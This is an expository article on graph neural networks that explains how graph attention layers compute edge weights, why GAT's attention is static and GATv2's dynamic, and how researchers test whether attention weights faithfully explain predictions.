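# Learned attention masks as explanations for graph neural networks: how they are computed and how their faithfulness is tested

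## Graph neural networks and what it means to explain their predictions

A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and in most applications each node also has a list of numbers called its features. A molecule can be represented as a graph in which the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are documents, and an edge joins two documents when one cites the other. Researchers use graph neural networks to predict the properties of candidate drugs, detect financial fraud and forecast traffic. In several of these uses, the person relying on the prediction, such as a chemist or a fraud investigator, also wants to know which part of the graph produced it.

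A common way to explain a graph neural network's prediction is to score every edge and show the user the highest-scoring edges. Some networks already compute such scores because they learn how heavily to weight each edge. For others, a separate procedure learns the scores after the network is trained. In both cases, tests are needed to establish whether the highlighted edges are the ones the prediction depends on.

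Two tasks recur throughout the literature. In node classification, the network assigns a label to individual nodes. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses several datasets for this task, including Cora, a citation network of 2,708 documents and 5,429 links. Each document has 1,433 features that record which words it contains, and the network must sort the documents into seven classes after training on only 20 labelled documents from each. In graph classification, the network assigns one label to a whole graph. For example, the task in MUTAG, a widely used collection of molecules, is to predict whether a molecule causes genetic mutations.

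### Message passing

Almost all graph neural networks share one basic operation, which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) described as a common form for at least eight earlier models. A layer starts with a vector $h_v$ for every node $v$. In the first layer, this vector contains the node's features. The layer then updates the vectors in three steps.

1. For each neighbour $u$ of $v$, it computes a message from the vectors of $u$ and $v$ and, if the edge has features of its own (a bond type, for instance), from those as well.
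2. It aggregates the messages that arrive at $v$ into a single vector, by an operation such as a sum that gives the same result in whatever order the neighbours come.
3. It updates $v$ by combining this aggregate with the old vector of $v$.

In symbols, with $M$ for the message function, $U$ for the update function and $N(v)$ for the neighbours of $v$:

$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_u, h_v, e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v).$$

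Training sets the parameters inside $M$ and $U$. Every node uses the same two functions, so a single trained network can process graphs of any size and shape. An undirected edge carries two messages per layer, one in each direction.

A nitro group is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens. If one is attached to a carbon atom in a ring, then after one layer the carbon's vector contains information about its direct neighbours, including the nitrogen, but not about the oxygens. The nitrogen's vector now contains information about the oxygens, which its message passes to the carbon in the second layer. After two layers, the carbon's vector can therefore reflect that the neighbouring nitrogen belongs to a nitro group rather than some other group.

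A network with $L$ layers computes a node's final vector from the nodes at most $L$ edges away. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, estimates that this region grows roughly as the average number of neighbours raised to the power $L$. Documents in Cora have about four links on average, so the estimate gives 16 documents for two layers and 256 for four. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, call the region and the message steps inside it the node's computation graph. In node classification, the search for an explanation can be limited to this graph, because an edge outside it cannot have influenced the prediction. In graph classification, a final step called the readout pools the vectors of all nodes into one vector for the graph, for example by summing them, so every edge, such as a bond in a molecule, is a candidate for the explanation.

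The network finally turns the vector of the node or graph into one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

An explanation concerns one class, normally the one the network predicted, and the logit of that class is called the target logit. The logit and the probability of the class can respond quite differently to the same change in the graph. With two classes and logits of 8 and 0, the probability of the first class is 0.9997. If removing an edge lowers the target logit from 8 to 6, the probability falls only to 0.9975, and if removing an edge lowers both logits by the same amount, the probability does not change. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, found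 experimentally that the result of a test on explanations can depend on whether the logit or the probability is used.

### Fixed and learned edge weights

Architectures differ mainly in how they weight the messages before adding them up. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}},$$

where $\tilde d$ is the number of edges at a node plus one, because the network also adds an edge from each node to itself. This degree normalisation gives less weight to messages from nodes with many connections. If $v$ has three neighbours, a neighbour with no other edges gets a weight of 0.354, and a neighbour with 15 edges gets 0.125. What the two documents or atoms contain makes no difference to these numbers; they follow from the shape of the graph alone.

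*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an even simpler model, the graph isomorphism network (GIN). It adds up the neighbours' vectors with a weight of one each, adds the node's own vector multiplied by a scaling factor, and passes the result through a small neural network. GIN uses a sum because, as the paper proves, a sum can preserve the complete collection of neighbour values, including repetitions, while a mean or a maximum cannot. For example, suppose one node has neighbours with the values 1 and 2, and another has neighbours with the values 1, 1, 2 and 2. The mean is 1.5 for both nodes and the maximum is 2 for both, but the sums are 3 and 6.

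Neither GCN nor GIN can learn to weight neighbours differently according to their features. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, made this possible by letting the network compute a weight for each edge, called an attention weight, from the features of the nodes at its two ends. The attention weights on the edges entering a node are normalised to sum to one. For example, suppose a node has neighbours a, b and c, whose unweighted messages would add 0.1, 3 and −1 to the target logit. A plain sum gives 2.1 and an equal average gives 0.7. If an attention layer assigns the weights 0.676, 0.249 and 0.075, the result is about 0.74. The same layer would assign different weights if the four nodes had different features.

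### What an explanation has to get right

An edge attribution gives each edge a score for its contribution to a particular prediction. Keeping only the highest-scoring edges gives an explanation subgraph, a small part of the input that a user can inspect. For molecules that a network had classified by their mutagenic effect, Ying and colleagues obtained subgraphs containing nitro groups and rings, which a chemist would recognise as relevant.

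An explanation that looks right to people is only limited evidence of how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models, separates two properties that many papers had treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reaches its prediction. In work on graphs, plausibility usually means agreement with a known answer, such as a pattern that the researchers planted in the data.

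An experiment in *GNNInterpreter* (2022) shows how an explanation could be plausible without being faithful. The network classified artificial graphs by the small motif each contained, and one class was defined by a house-shaped motif called House-X. The researchers suspected that the network relied on features that were only partly correct, so they built eight misleading motifs and put them into graphs in place of the real one. The network still classified a large portion of these graphs as House-X. An explainer that highlighted the complete motif for every House-X prediction would match every edge of the planted answer and score perfectly on plausibility. But the network evidently does not need the complete motif, so the explanation would misrepresent the rule the network learned, and a user who trusted it would miss the defect.

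Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings nor human-provided correct answers, because both measure what the model ought to do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) takes the same position for graph networks. How much faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. When a judge reads a model's prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation to be the model's actual grounds, Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

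Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility because there is no independent record of the model's reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The two most common proxies for graphs are sufficiency and necessity, which fidelity scores quantify. Both concepts come from logic, where if S implies N, then S is sufficient for N and N is necessary for S. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) uses causal inference to apply them to subgraphs. An explanation subgraph is sufficient if the network makes the same prediction from the subgraph alone, and necessary if the prediction changes when the subgraph is removed.

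Sufficiency and necessity are independent of each other. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" whenever a molecule contains at least one nitro group, and a given molecule contains two. Each group is sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary, because the other remains if one is removed. When a prediction depends on a ring, each bond in the ring is necessary, but no single bond is sufficient. Ying and colleagues cite cases like the ring as a reason why one cannot treat the joint effect of several edges as a simple sum of their individual effects. This is a difficulty for any method that assigns each edge a single score.

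On the stronger of its two readings, sufficiency requires every graph that contains the explanation to receive the same label. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, proved that such explanations exist for a whole task only if no graph in it is part of a larger graph with a different label. In MUTAG, 14% of the molecules are part of a larger molecule with a different label. One mutagenic molecule, for example, is a subgraph of a non-mutagenic one, so even the whole molecule is not a sufficient explanation of its own label. Nine of the ten datasets that Weinbauer and colleagues examined, which included proteins and text as well as molecules, contained such cases.

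The weaker reading, deletion sufficiency, requires only that the prediction stay the same when one deletes the rest of the input graph. Most practical tests use some version of it. An explainer can always satisfy it by returning the whole graph, and Weinbauer and colleagues identify tasks where explanations that satisfy it carry no information about the classifier. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) uses a somewhat stricter test, which samples many subgraphs of the input that contain the explanation and checks whether the classifier predicts the same class for them.

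### Explanations from inside the model and explanations fitted afterwards

One of the two ways to explain a network's prediction is post-hoc, which means fitting an explanation to a network that is already trained. The standard example is GNNExplainer (Ying et al.), which leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for a small set of edges and features that preserves the prediction. This procedure works with any message-passing network. However, the fitted scores played no part in the original prediction. They come from a second optimisation, which has its own objective and can fail in its own ways.

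The alternative is to take the explanation from something the network computed while making the prediction. Self-explaining networks do this by design. One part selects a subgraph and another part predicts from it, so a network that labels a molecule as toxic also returns the subgraph it presents as responsible. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that such explanations are faithful by construction, because the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) supports their caution by showing that the subgraph a self-explaining network presents can be entirely unrelated to how the network arrives at its label.

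Attention weights come from inside the network, and they are appealing as explanations. They require no extra computation, because the network already computes them to make its prediction. Each edge has one weight per attention mechanism in each layer, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is easy to show as line thickness. Most importantly, unlike a mask fitted afterwards, the weights are used in computing the prediction. The network multiplies each message by its weight before adding it to the others, so a weight near zero means that little of that message got through in that layer. Veličković and colleagues suggested in the original paper that analysing the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", as it had in machine translation.

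The first objection came from Ying and colleagues, who pointed out that an edge has the same attention weight for the predictions at all nodes, although it may be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's. In the Cora citation dataset, for example, a network that classifies all the papers in one pass computes a single set of weights for the citation between two papers. Those weights are the same whether a user asks about the classification of one of those papers or of a third paper two links away.

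## How a graph attention layer computes its weights

A graph attention network (GAT) consists of several graph attention layers. Each layer computes its attention weights in a few steps, which Veličković and colleagues described in the original GAT paper. Some limits on what a reader can learn from the weights follow from the arithmetic of these steps.

### From node vectors to attention weights

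In a graph attention layer, each node $v$ receives messages from its neighbours $u$. The layer first multiplies every node's feature vector by a learned matrix $W$. This linear projection produces a new, usually shorter vector. In the network that Veličković and colleagues trained on Cora, each projection in the first layer reduces a document's 1,433 word features to eight numbers.

The layer then joins the projected vectors of $v$ and $u$ end to end, which the symbol $\Vert$ denotes, and takes the dot product of the result with a learned vector $a$. In other words, it multiplies each entry by the matching entry of $a$ and adds up the products. This gives one raw value per edge:

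$$r_{uv} = a^\top [W h_v \,\Vert\, W h_u].$$

Next comes a function called LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative numbers by a small slope. Veličković and colleagues used a slope of 0.2. The output is the attention score:

$$s_{uv} = \text{LeakyReLU}(r_{uv}) = \begin{cases} r_{uv} & \text{if } r_{uv} \ge 0,\\ 0.2\, r_{uv} & \text{if } r_{uv} < 0.\end{cases}$$

LeakyReLU never changes the order of the raw values, but it moves the negative ones closer to zero and therefore closer to each other.

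A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It is the same function that converts logits into class probabilities, except that the total now runs over the neighbours of $v$:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{e^{s_{uv}}}{\sum_{u' \in N(v)} e^{s_{u'v}}}.$$

The weights on the edges entering $v$ are therefore all positive and sum to one, and nodes with no edge to $v$ get no weight. *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* (2026) calls this masked neighbourhood attention and contrasts it with graph transformers, which usually compute attention across the whole graph. Restricting attention to neighbours also saves much computation. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) points out that scoring every pair of nodes in a network of 50,000 publications would produce on the order of a billion numbers.

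Finally, the layer multiplies each neighbour's projected vector by its weight, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{uv} W h_u\Big).$$

In the original design, $N(v)$ includes $v$ itself, so one of the weights belongs to a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself. The example with neighbours a, b and c leaves out the self-loop to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose that the raw values for the three neighbours are 2, 1 and −1. The remaining steps then give the weights from the previous section:

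| Neighbour | Raw value | Score | Exponential of score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.676 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.249 |
| c | −1 | −0.2 | 0.819 | 0.075 |

The exponentials add up to 10.926, and each neighbour's weight is its exponential divided by that total. Without LeakyReLU, c's score would stay at its raw value of −1, and c's weight would be only 0.035.

Most graph attention networks carry out this procedure several times in parallel within a layer. Each copy, called a head, has its own $W$ and $a$. The layer usually concatenates the outputs of its heads, although Veličković and colleagues averaged them when the last layer had more than one. Their network for Cora has eight heads in the first layer and one in the second, so each direction of a citation link has nine attention weights. An edge can have a large weight in one head and a small one in another, and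 the weights do not show how much the later parts of the network rely on each head. Some variants make this reliance explicit, such as GaAN, described in *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms*, which uses a learned gate to scale the output of each head.

### What the softmax means for a reader of the weights

The weights at a node depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Scores of −8, −9 and −10.2 therefore give the same weights as 2, 1 and −0.2. The weight of a is about 2.72 times the weight of b because its score is higher by one. For the same reason, weights at different nodes are not directly comparable. An edge with a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 1 if it is the only edge entering its node, while the edge from a has a higher score,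 2, but a lower weight, 0.676.

This also means the weights at a node cannot all be low. If none of the three neighbours has anything to do with the label of $v$, their weights still average one third. This misled a user in *How to retrieve attention weights from GAT?*, a thread on the forum of the software library DGL. The user had seen varied weights in a visualisation of Cora, but the values looked uniform when printed. A reply attributes the variety mainly to differences in the number of edges per node, since a node with a single edge always gives it a weight of 1.

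A self-loop partly solves this problem, because the layer can put most of the weight on the node itself. *GATE* (2024) argues that a standard GAT does not easily learn to do this. It proposes a layer that controls the contributions of the node and its neighbours separately, so training can switch the neighbours off more easily.

Weights also shrink as the number of neighbours grows. If all scores at a node lie between $m$ and $M$, the largest weight that any of its $n$ edges can have is

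$$\frac{e^{M}}{e^{M} + (n-1)\,e^{m}}.$$

With scores in the example's range, −0.2 to 2, an edge's weight can be at most 0.82 among three neighbours and 0.084 among 100. The top-scoring edge among 100 can therefore have about the same weight as c, the lowest-scoring edge among three. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that weights computed from bounded scores must shrink in proportion to $1/n$. It also reports that the weights of an attention model trained on sets of up to 16 items became closer to uniform on larger sets.

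A single cutoff for the whole graph is therefore a poor way to select edges. Keeping every edge with a weight above 0.1 would retain all edges at nodes with one or two evenly weighted neighbours, but remove nearly all edges at a node with hundreds. In ogbn-proteins, a benchmark network of proteins, for example, the average node has 597 neighbours, and an even split would give each a weight of 0.0017. Comparing a weight with $1/n$, its value under an even split, is more informative. The weight of 0.676 on a is about twice the even share, while a weight of 0.084 among 100 neighbours is more than eight times as large as an even split would give.

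### Why GAT ranks shared neighbours in the same order

The first half of the vector $a$ multiplies the features of the receiving node, and the second half multiplies those of the neighbour. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ stand for the two halves, the raw value splits into a sum:

$$r_{uv} = a_1^\top W h_v + a_2^\top W h_u = q_v + k_u.$$

The query term $q_v$ depends only on the receiving node, which the literature on attention calls the query, and the neighbour term $k_u$ depends only on the neighbour. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* observes that no term multiplies the features of one node by those of the other. The raw value for a citation can therefore reflect what each paper is about, but no part of it measures whether the two papers share a topic.

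Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, showed that this severely limits the weights. The query term adds the same amount to the raw value of every neighbour of $v$, so the order of the raw values depends only on the neighbour terms. LeakyReLU and the softmax preserve that order. Another node with the same neighbours has a different query term but ranks them in the same order. Brody and colleagues call this static attention. They define a scoring function as static if the same neighbour scores at least as high as every other, whichever node receives the messages.

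To see this in the example, suppose the neighbour terms of a, b and c are 1, 0 and −2, and the query term of $v$ is 1. The table adds two nodes, $x$ and $y$, with the same three neighbours but different query terms.

| Receiving node | Query term | Raw values (a, b, c) | Scores (a, b, c) | Weights (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 1 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 |
| $v$ | 1 | 2, 1, −1 | 2, 1, −0.2 | 0.676, 0.249, 0.075 |
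| $y$ | −1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −0.2, −0.6 | 0.422, 0.346, 0.232 |

Neighbour a ranks first and c last in every row. The receiving node affects only what Brody and colleagues call the sharpness of the distribution, and only within limits. When all raw values are positive, a larger query term adds the same amount to every score. The softmax cancels this addition, so the weights at $x$ would stay the same with a query term of 10. When none of the raw values is positive, LeakyReLU shrinks all the gaps to a fifth of their size, and the weights cannot become flatter than those at $y$. Without LeakyReLU, the receiving node's features would have no effect on its neighbours' weights.

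Suppose that $x$, $v$ and $y$ are papers that all cite a, b and c, and that c is the only one of the three on the same topic as $y$. If a has the highest neighbour term, its line would be the thickest at every paper with these references. A reader who sees the thick line from a to $y$ will probably still conclude that a matters especially for $y$. Ying and colleagues had objected that an edge keeps the same weight whichever node's prediction a user asks about. Static attention has the further problem that it ranks a node's neighbours in an order that does not depend on the node.

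The result holds separately for each head, so a layer with eight heads can have eight different orders, each of which applies to the whole graph. Brody and colleagues note that a 2018 paper had already described the order-preserving property and presented it as desirable.

### GATv2 and the lookup problem

The restriction comes from the sequence of operations. GAT multiplies by $W$ and then by $a$ with nothing nonlinear in between, so the two steps amount to a single linear one. Brody and colleagues proposed a variant called GATv2, which moves LeakyReLU between them:

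$$\text{GAT: } s_{uv} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_v \Vert W h_u]\big), \qquad \text{GATv2: } s_{uv} = a^\top\, \text{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_v \Vert h_u]\big).$$

GATv2 multiplies the two nodes' features by $W$, producing several numbers that can each combine features of both nodes. It applies LeakyReLU to each number before summing them with the weights in $a$, so the score no longer splits into a query term and a neighbour term.

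A small case shows the difference. Suppose each node has a single feature, which is +1 for one topic and −1 for the other, and the layer should give more weight to neighbours on the same topic. GAT cannot do this for both kinds of node. A +1 node requires the neighbour term of +1 nodes to be the larger one, and a −1 node requires the opposite. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Attention Retrospective*, constructed a score of the GATv2 form that solves the problem with four intermediate numbers:

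$$x_v + x_u, \quad -x_v - x_u, \quad x_v - x_u, \quad x_u - x_v.$$

LeakyReLU is applied to each of the four numbers, and the score is the sum of the first pair minus the sum of the second. If both features are +1, the four numbers are 2, −2, 0 and 0. LeakyReLU turns −2 into −0.4, so the score is 1.6. If one feature is +1 and the other is −1, the score is −1.6. For a node with one neighbour of each topic, the layer therefore gives a weight of 0.961 to the neighbour that shares the node's topic and 0.039 to the other, whichever topic the node has.

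Brody and colleagues proved that GATv2 computes dynamic attention. This means that for any choice of one neighbour per node, some setting of the parameters gives each node's chosen neighbour the highest score. The proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

The DictionaryLookup problem was designed to test whether the restriction matters in training. Each graph has $k$ key nodes and $k$ query nodes, with an edge between every key node and every query node. A key node has a letter and a number, and a query node has only a letter. For each query node, the network must predict the number on the key node with the same letter. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from graph to graph, so the network cannot memorise it. One layer can solve the task if it can assign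 each query node's highest attention weight to a different one of the same $k$ neighbours.

The researchers trained a separate model for each graph size, using 80% of the graphs for training and the rest for testing. GAT with one head failed to fit even the training graphs at any size, however long they trained it. With eight heads it fitted the training graphs but did poorly on the test graphs. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both with a single head, including at $k = 100$. In the plotted weights for graphs with ten key nodes, GAT's largest weight was on the eighth key node for all ten query nodes, while GATv2's was on a different key node for each.

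GATv2's advantage over GAT is usually much smaller on ordinary benchmarks. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, GATv2 with eight heads classified 71.87% of the test papers correctly and GAT 71.54%. In some link-prediction tasks, a network without attention did better than both. Brody and colleagues report that Veličković said GAT was designed for datasets such as Cora, which may have a single underlying order of "globally important" nodes. Similar accuracy does not show that the weights are equally useful as explanations. If most nodes in a dataset can share one order of neighbours, GAT loses little accuracy, but its weights still cannot show which neighbours are particularly relevant to one node.

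The distinction between static and dynamic attention is also rather coarse. *KAA* (2025) argues that most scoring functions in use are already dynamic, so the criterion hardly separates them, and that adding a minus sign and an absolute value is enough to make GAT's score non-static. With a score such as $-|q_v + k_u|$, the highest-scoring neighbour is the one whose term comes closest to cancelling the query term. In the example, this would be neighbour a for a query term of −1 and neighbour c for a query term of 2. Such a score can rank neighbours differently at different nodes, but it still reduces each node to two numbers per head.

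Both versions are still used and called graph attention, so anyone interpreting the weights needs to know which one produced them. StressGAT, a recent model that recognises stress from facial movements, uses GATv2. *Explainable graph attention network for stress recognition (StressGAT) via differential action units* (2026) explains that GATv2 was chosen over static attention because it can rank neighbours adaptively. Adaptive ranking removes one obstacle to reading the weights as an explanation of a particular node's prediction, but the formula cannot show whether the prediction depends on the top-ranked neighbours.

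### When attention weights become nearly uniform

An attention layer that can give a node's neighbours very different weights may still give them similar ones. Fountoulakis and colleagues analysed when this happens, using random graphs in which every node belongs to one of two classes. A node's features are the centre of its class, $\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability $p$ and two nodes of different classes with probability $q$. In a graph where same-class edges are more common, a useful attention layer would give high weights to edges within a class and low weights to edges between classes.

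If the distance between the class centres is much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $n$ is the number of nodes, the four-number score described above separates the two kinds of edge almost perfectly. If $p$ is also at least as large as $q$, nearly all the weight goes to neighbours in the same class. At this distance, however, a linear classifier can label every node correctly from the features alone, so the task doesn't require the attention weights.

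If the distance is comparable to the noise, no attention mechanism that computes its scores from the features of the two nodes can separate the edges reliably. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that any such mechanism mistakes at least about 5% of the edges between classes for edges within a class when the length of $\mu$ equals $\sigma$, and at least about 19% when it is half of $\sigma$. For the original GAT, they also proved that at almost every node, at least nine tenths of the neighbours from each class have weights of order $1/n_v$, where $n_v$ is the number of neighbours. The scores in this case are mostly noise, so they carry little information about which neighbours share the node's class.

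Weights "of order $1/n_v$" stay within some constant factor of an even split as the graph grows. The theorem does not require that factor to be close to one, so the weights can vary more than the word "uniform" suggests. In experiments on synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes, the weights of both GAT and the four-number score clustered around the even split when the features were noisy. When the features were clear, the four-number score separated the two kinds of edge, but GAT still did not.

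Fountoulakis and colleagues found a similar pattern on Cora and three other citation networks after they moved the class centres closer together or further apart. They set the attention parameters from their theory instead of learning them, so these experiments show how particular scoring functions behave as the noise changes, but not what training would produce.

*On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (2022) compared how attention and uniform averaging distributed weight across edges in real datasets. Both gave most of the weight to edges between nodes of the same class, in about the same proportion. Attention therefore did little to reduce the influence of neighbours from other classes, which the paper gives as the reason neither method was clearly more accurate.

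Noisy features are one possible cause of near-uniform weights, and similarity between neighbours is another. In a citation network such as Cora, linked papers usually belong to the same class, so a plain average of the neighbours already works well and uneven weights would improve the results little. By contrast, the weights varied considerably on PPI, a dataset of protein interactions, according to the DGL forum reply.

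Near-uniform weights are easy to misread when a tool displays only their ranking. If four neighbours have weights of 0.252, 0.250, 0.249 and 0.249, one edge still ranks first, and a drawing that rescales line thickness to the range of the weights will make that edge stand out. The difference of 0.003 between the largest and smallest weights has almost no effect on the weighted sum unless the messages are very large.

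Good performance also doesn't imply one particular pattern of weights. Fountoulakis and colleagues showed that a different setting of their score puts almost all the weight on the self-loop, so the layer makes almost no use of the graph. This is useful when edges between classes are as common as edges within them, because averaging the neighbours would then mix the classes. If the features are clear enough, the layer classifies every node correctly with either setting, even though a reader would find most of the weight on neighbours in the node's own class with one setting and on the node itself with the other.

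## From attention weights to a score for each edge

A user who sees only an attention weight learns how strongly the layer scaled a neighbour's message, but nothing about what the message contained.

### What an attention weight leaves out

In the example with neighbours a, b and c, multiplying the value of each message by its weight gives the neighbour's contribution:

| Neighbour | Weight | Message value | Contribution to the target logit |
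|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.676 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| b | 0.249 | 3 | 0.746 |
| c | 0.075 | −1 | −0.075 |

The contributions add up to the output, 0.739. Edge a has almost three times the weight of b, but b contributes eleven times as much. A drawing that shows the weights as line thickness would make a look more important, although nearly all of the output comes from b.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) found the same mismatch in BERT, a language model built from attention layers. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages of text, although changing these weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each vector after the layer had multiplied it by its weight, and found that the markers contributed little. Markers with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors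 before weighting (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the large weights and short vectors largely cancelled out.

Vector length shows how much a message adds, but not in which direction. If each message in the example consisted only of its effect on the target logit, the weighted lengths would be 0.068, 0.746 and 0.075. Neighbour c would rank above a, even though c lowers the logit. Attention weights have the same problem, since they are always positive. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) looked for this error in a model that answers questions about images. In some cases, the image regions with the largest weights suppressed the model's answer. Methods that produce only positive scores, such as raw attention, did worst on the test.

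A weight also does not show which class a message favours. Suppose the three messages would add 0.5, −1 and 0 to the logit of a second class. With the same weights, that logit is 0.089, so the network predicts the first class. Edge a adds 0.068 to the logit of the first class and 0.338 to that of the second, which makes the prediction less certain. Yet a has the largest weight whichever class the user asks about.

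When a network has a single layer and applies nothing after the sum, the solution is to report each neighbour's contribution instead of its weight. In a deeper network, later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, so the output no longer splits into one term per neighbour. *Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the model. It starts from a system that answers biomedical questions with a language model that receives part of a knowledge graph, and replaces the system's graph neural network with one whose output is an exact sum of node contributions. On questions that used larger subgraphs, the system's first answer was correct 29.3% of the time with the new network, 28.2% with GAT and 34.1% with GIN.

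### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers in language processing debated whether attention weights explain predictions before the question received much notice in work on graphs. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main model was a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, followed by an attention layer that takes a weighted sum of these vectors.

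Neither expectation held consistently. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. They then kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. A user could have read either set as the reason for the prediction. There were exceptions, such as hospital records in which a few words clearly indicated diabetes. Moving the weights away from those words did change the prediction.

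The same manipulation works in the running example. Changing the weights to 0, 0.435 and 0.565 leaves the output at about 0.74, even though a's weight drops from the largest to zero.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes all its weights from parameters that it learned together with its other layers. The existence of alternatives also does not refute the original weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter regard as "an explanation; not the explanation". They proposed four tests:

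- **Uniform weights.** Train the model with equal weights and see whether it gets worse. On one news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random seeds.** Train the same model several times to see how much the weights vary anyway. For negative diabetes cases they varied considerably, so the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising.
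- **Weights as guides.** Give the weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation, and see whether they help it.
- **A trained adversary.** Train a complete second model to make the same predictions with different weights.

On film reviews, the adversary matched the original model's F1 score with substantially different weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found. But when the simpler model used a strongly divergent version of the adversary's weights, it scored only 0.700, compared with 0.905 for the original weights and 0.863 for uniform weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words were useful that the adversary's lacked. A dataset on types of anaemia was an exception, as the simpler model scored nearly the same with the original weights and the adversary's.

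Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They add that their adversarial models should concern anyone who expects attention to give a single faithful explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate rely mainly on experiments, so it is hard to tell how far their findings apply to other architectures.

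### Which arguments carry over to graphs

Graph attention also computes a weighted sum, so different weights can give the same output, but how much the weights can vary depends on the number of neighbours. The film reviews averaged 179 words, while a document in Cora has about four links. Suppose a node has four neighbours and a self-loop, and each message consists of eight numbers. In general, only one set of five weights produces the layer's exact output vector. Other weights change that vector, though they may still give the same predicted class. The weights can vary far more for a node with hundreds of neighbours, as in ogbn-proteins.

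The objection that a model's attention weights cannot vary freely is even stronger for the original GAT. The alternative weights in the example rank c first and a last, reversing the original order. GAT ranks shared neighbours in the same order at every node, so parameters that produced this ranking at one node would also produce it at every other node with the same neighbours. Editing the weights at a single node may therefore give an alternative that no trained GAT could compute. GATv2 does not have this restriction.

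Jain and Wallace's explanation for their weak correlations also applies to the deeper layers of a graph network. They suspected the BiLSTM, because it mixes information from other words into each word's vector, while a heatmap shows the weight as if it belonged to the original word alone. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 for film reviews. The first layer of a graph attention network resembles the simple encoder, but in later layers each node's vector already contains information from its neighbours. A large second-layer weight on a cited paper may therefore reflect the papers it is linked to as much as its own words.

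The test with uniform weights also applies directly to graph networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a network that weights all neighbours equally classifies a citation graph just as well, there is little reason to think that the learned weights were necessary for the predictions on that dataset.

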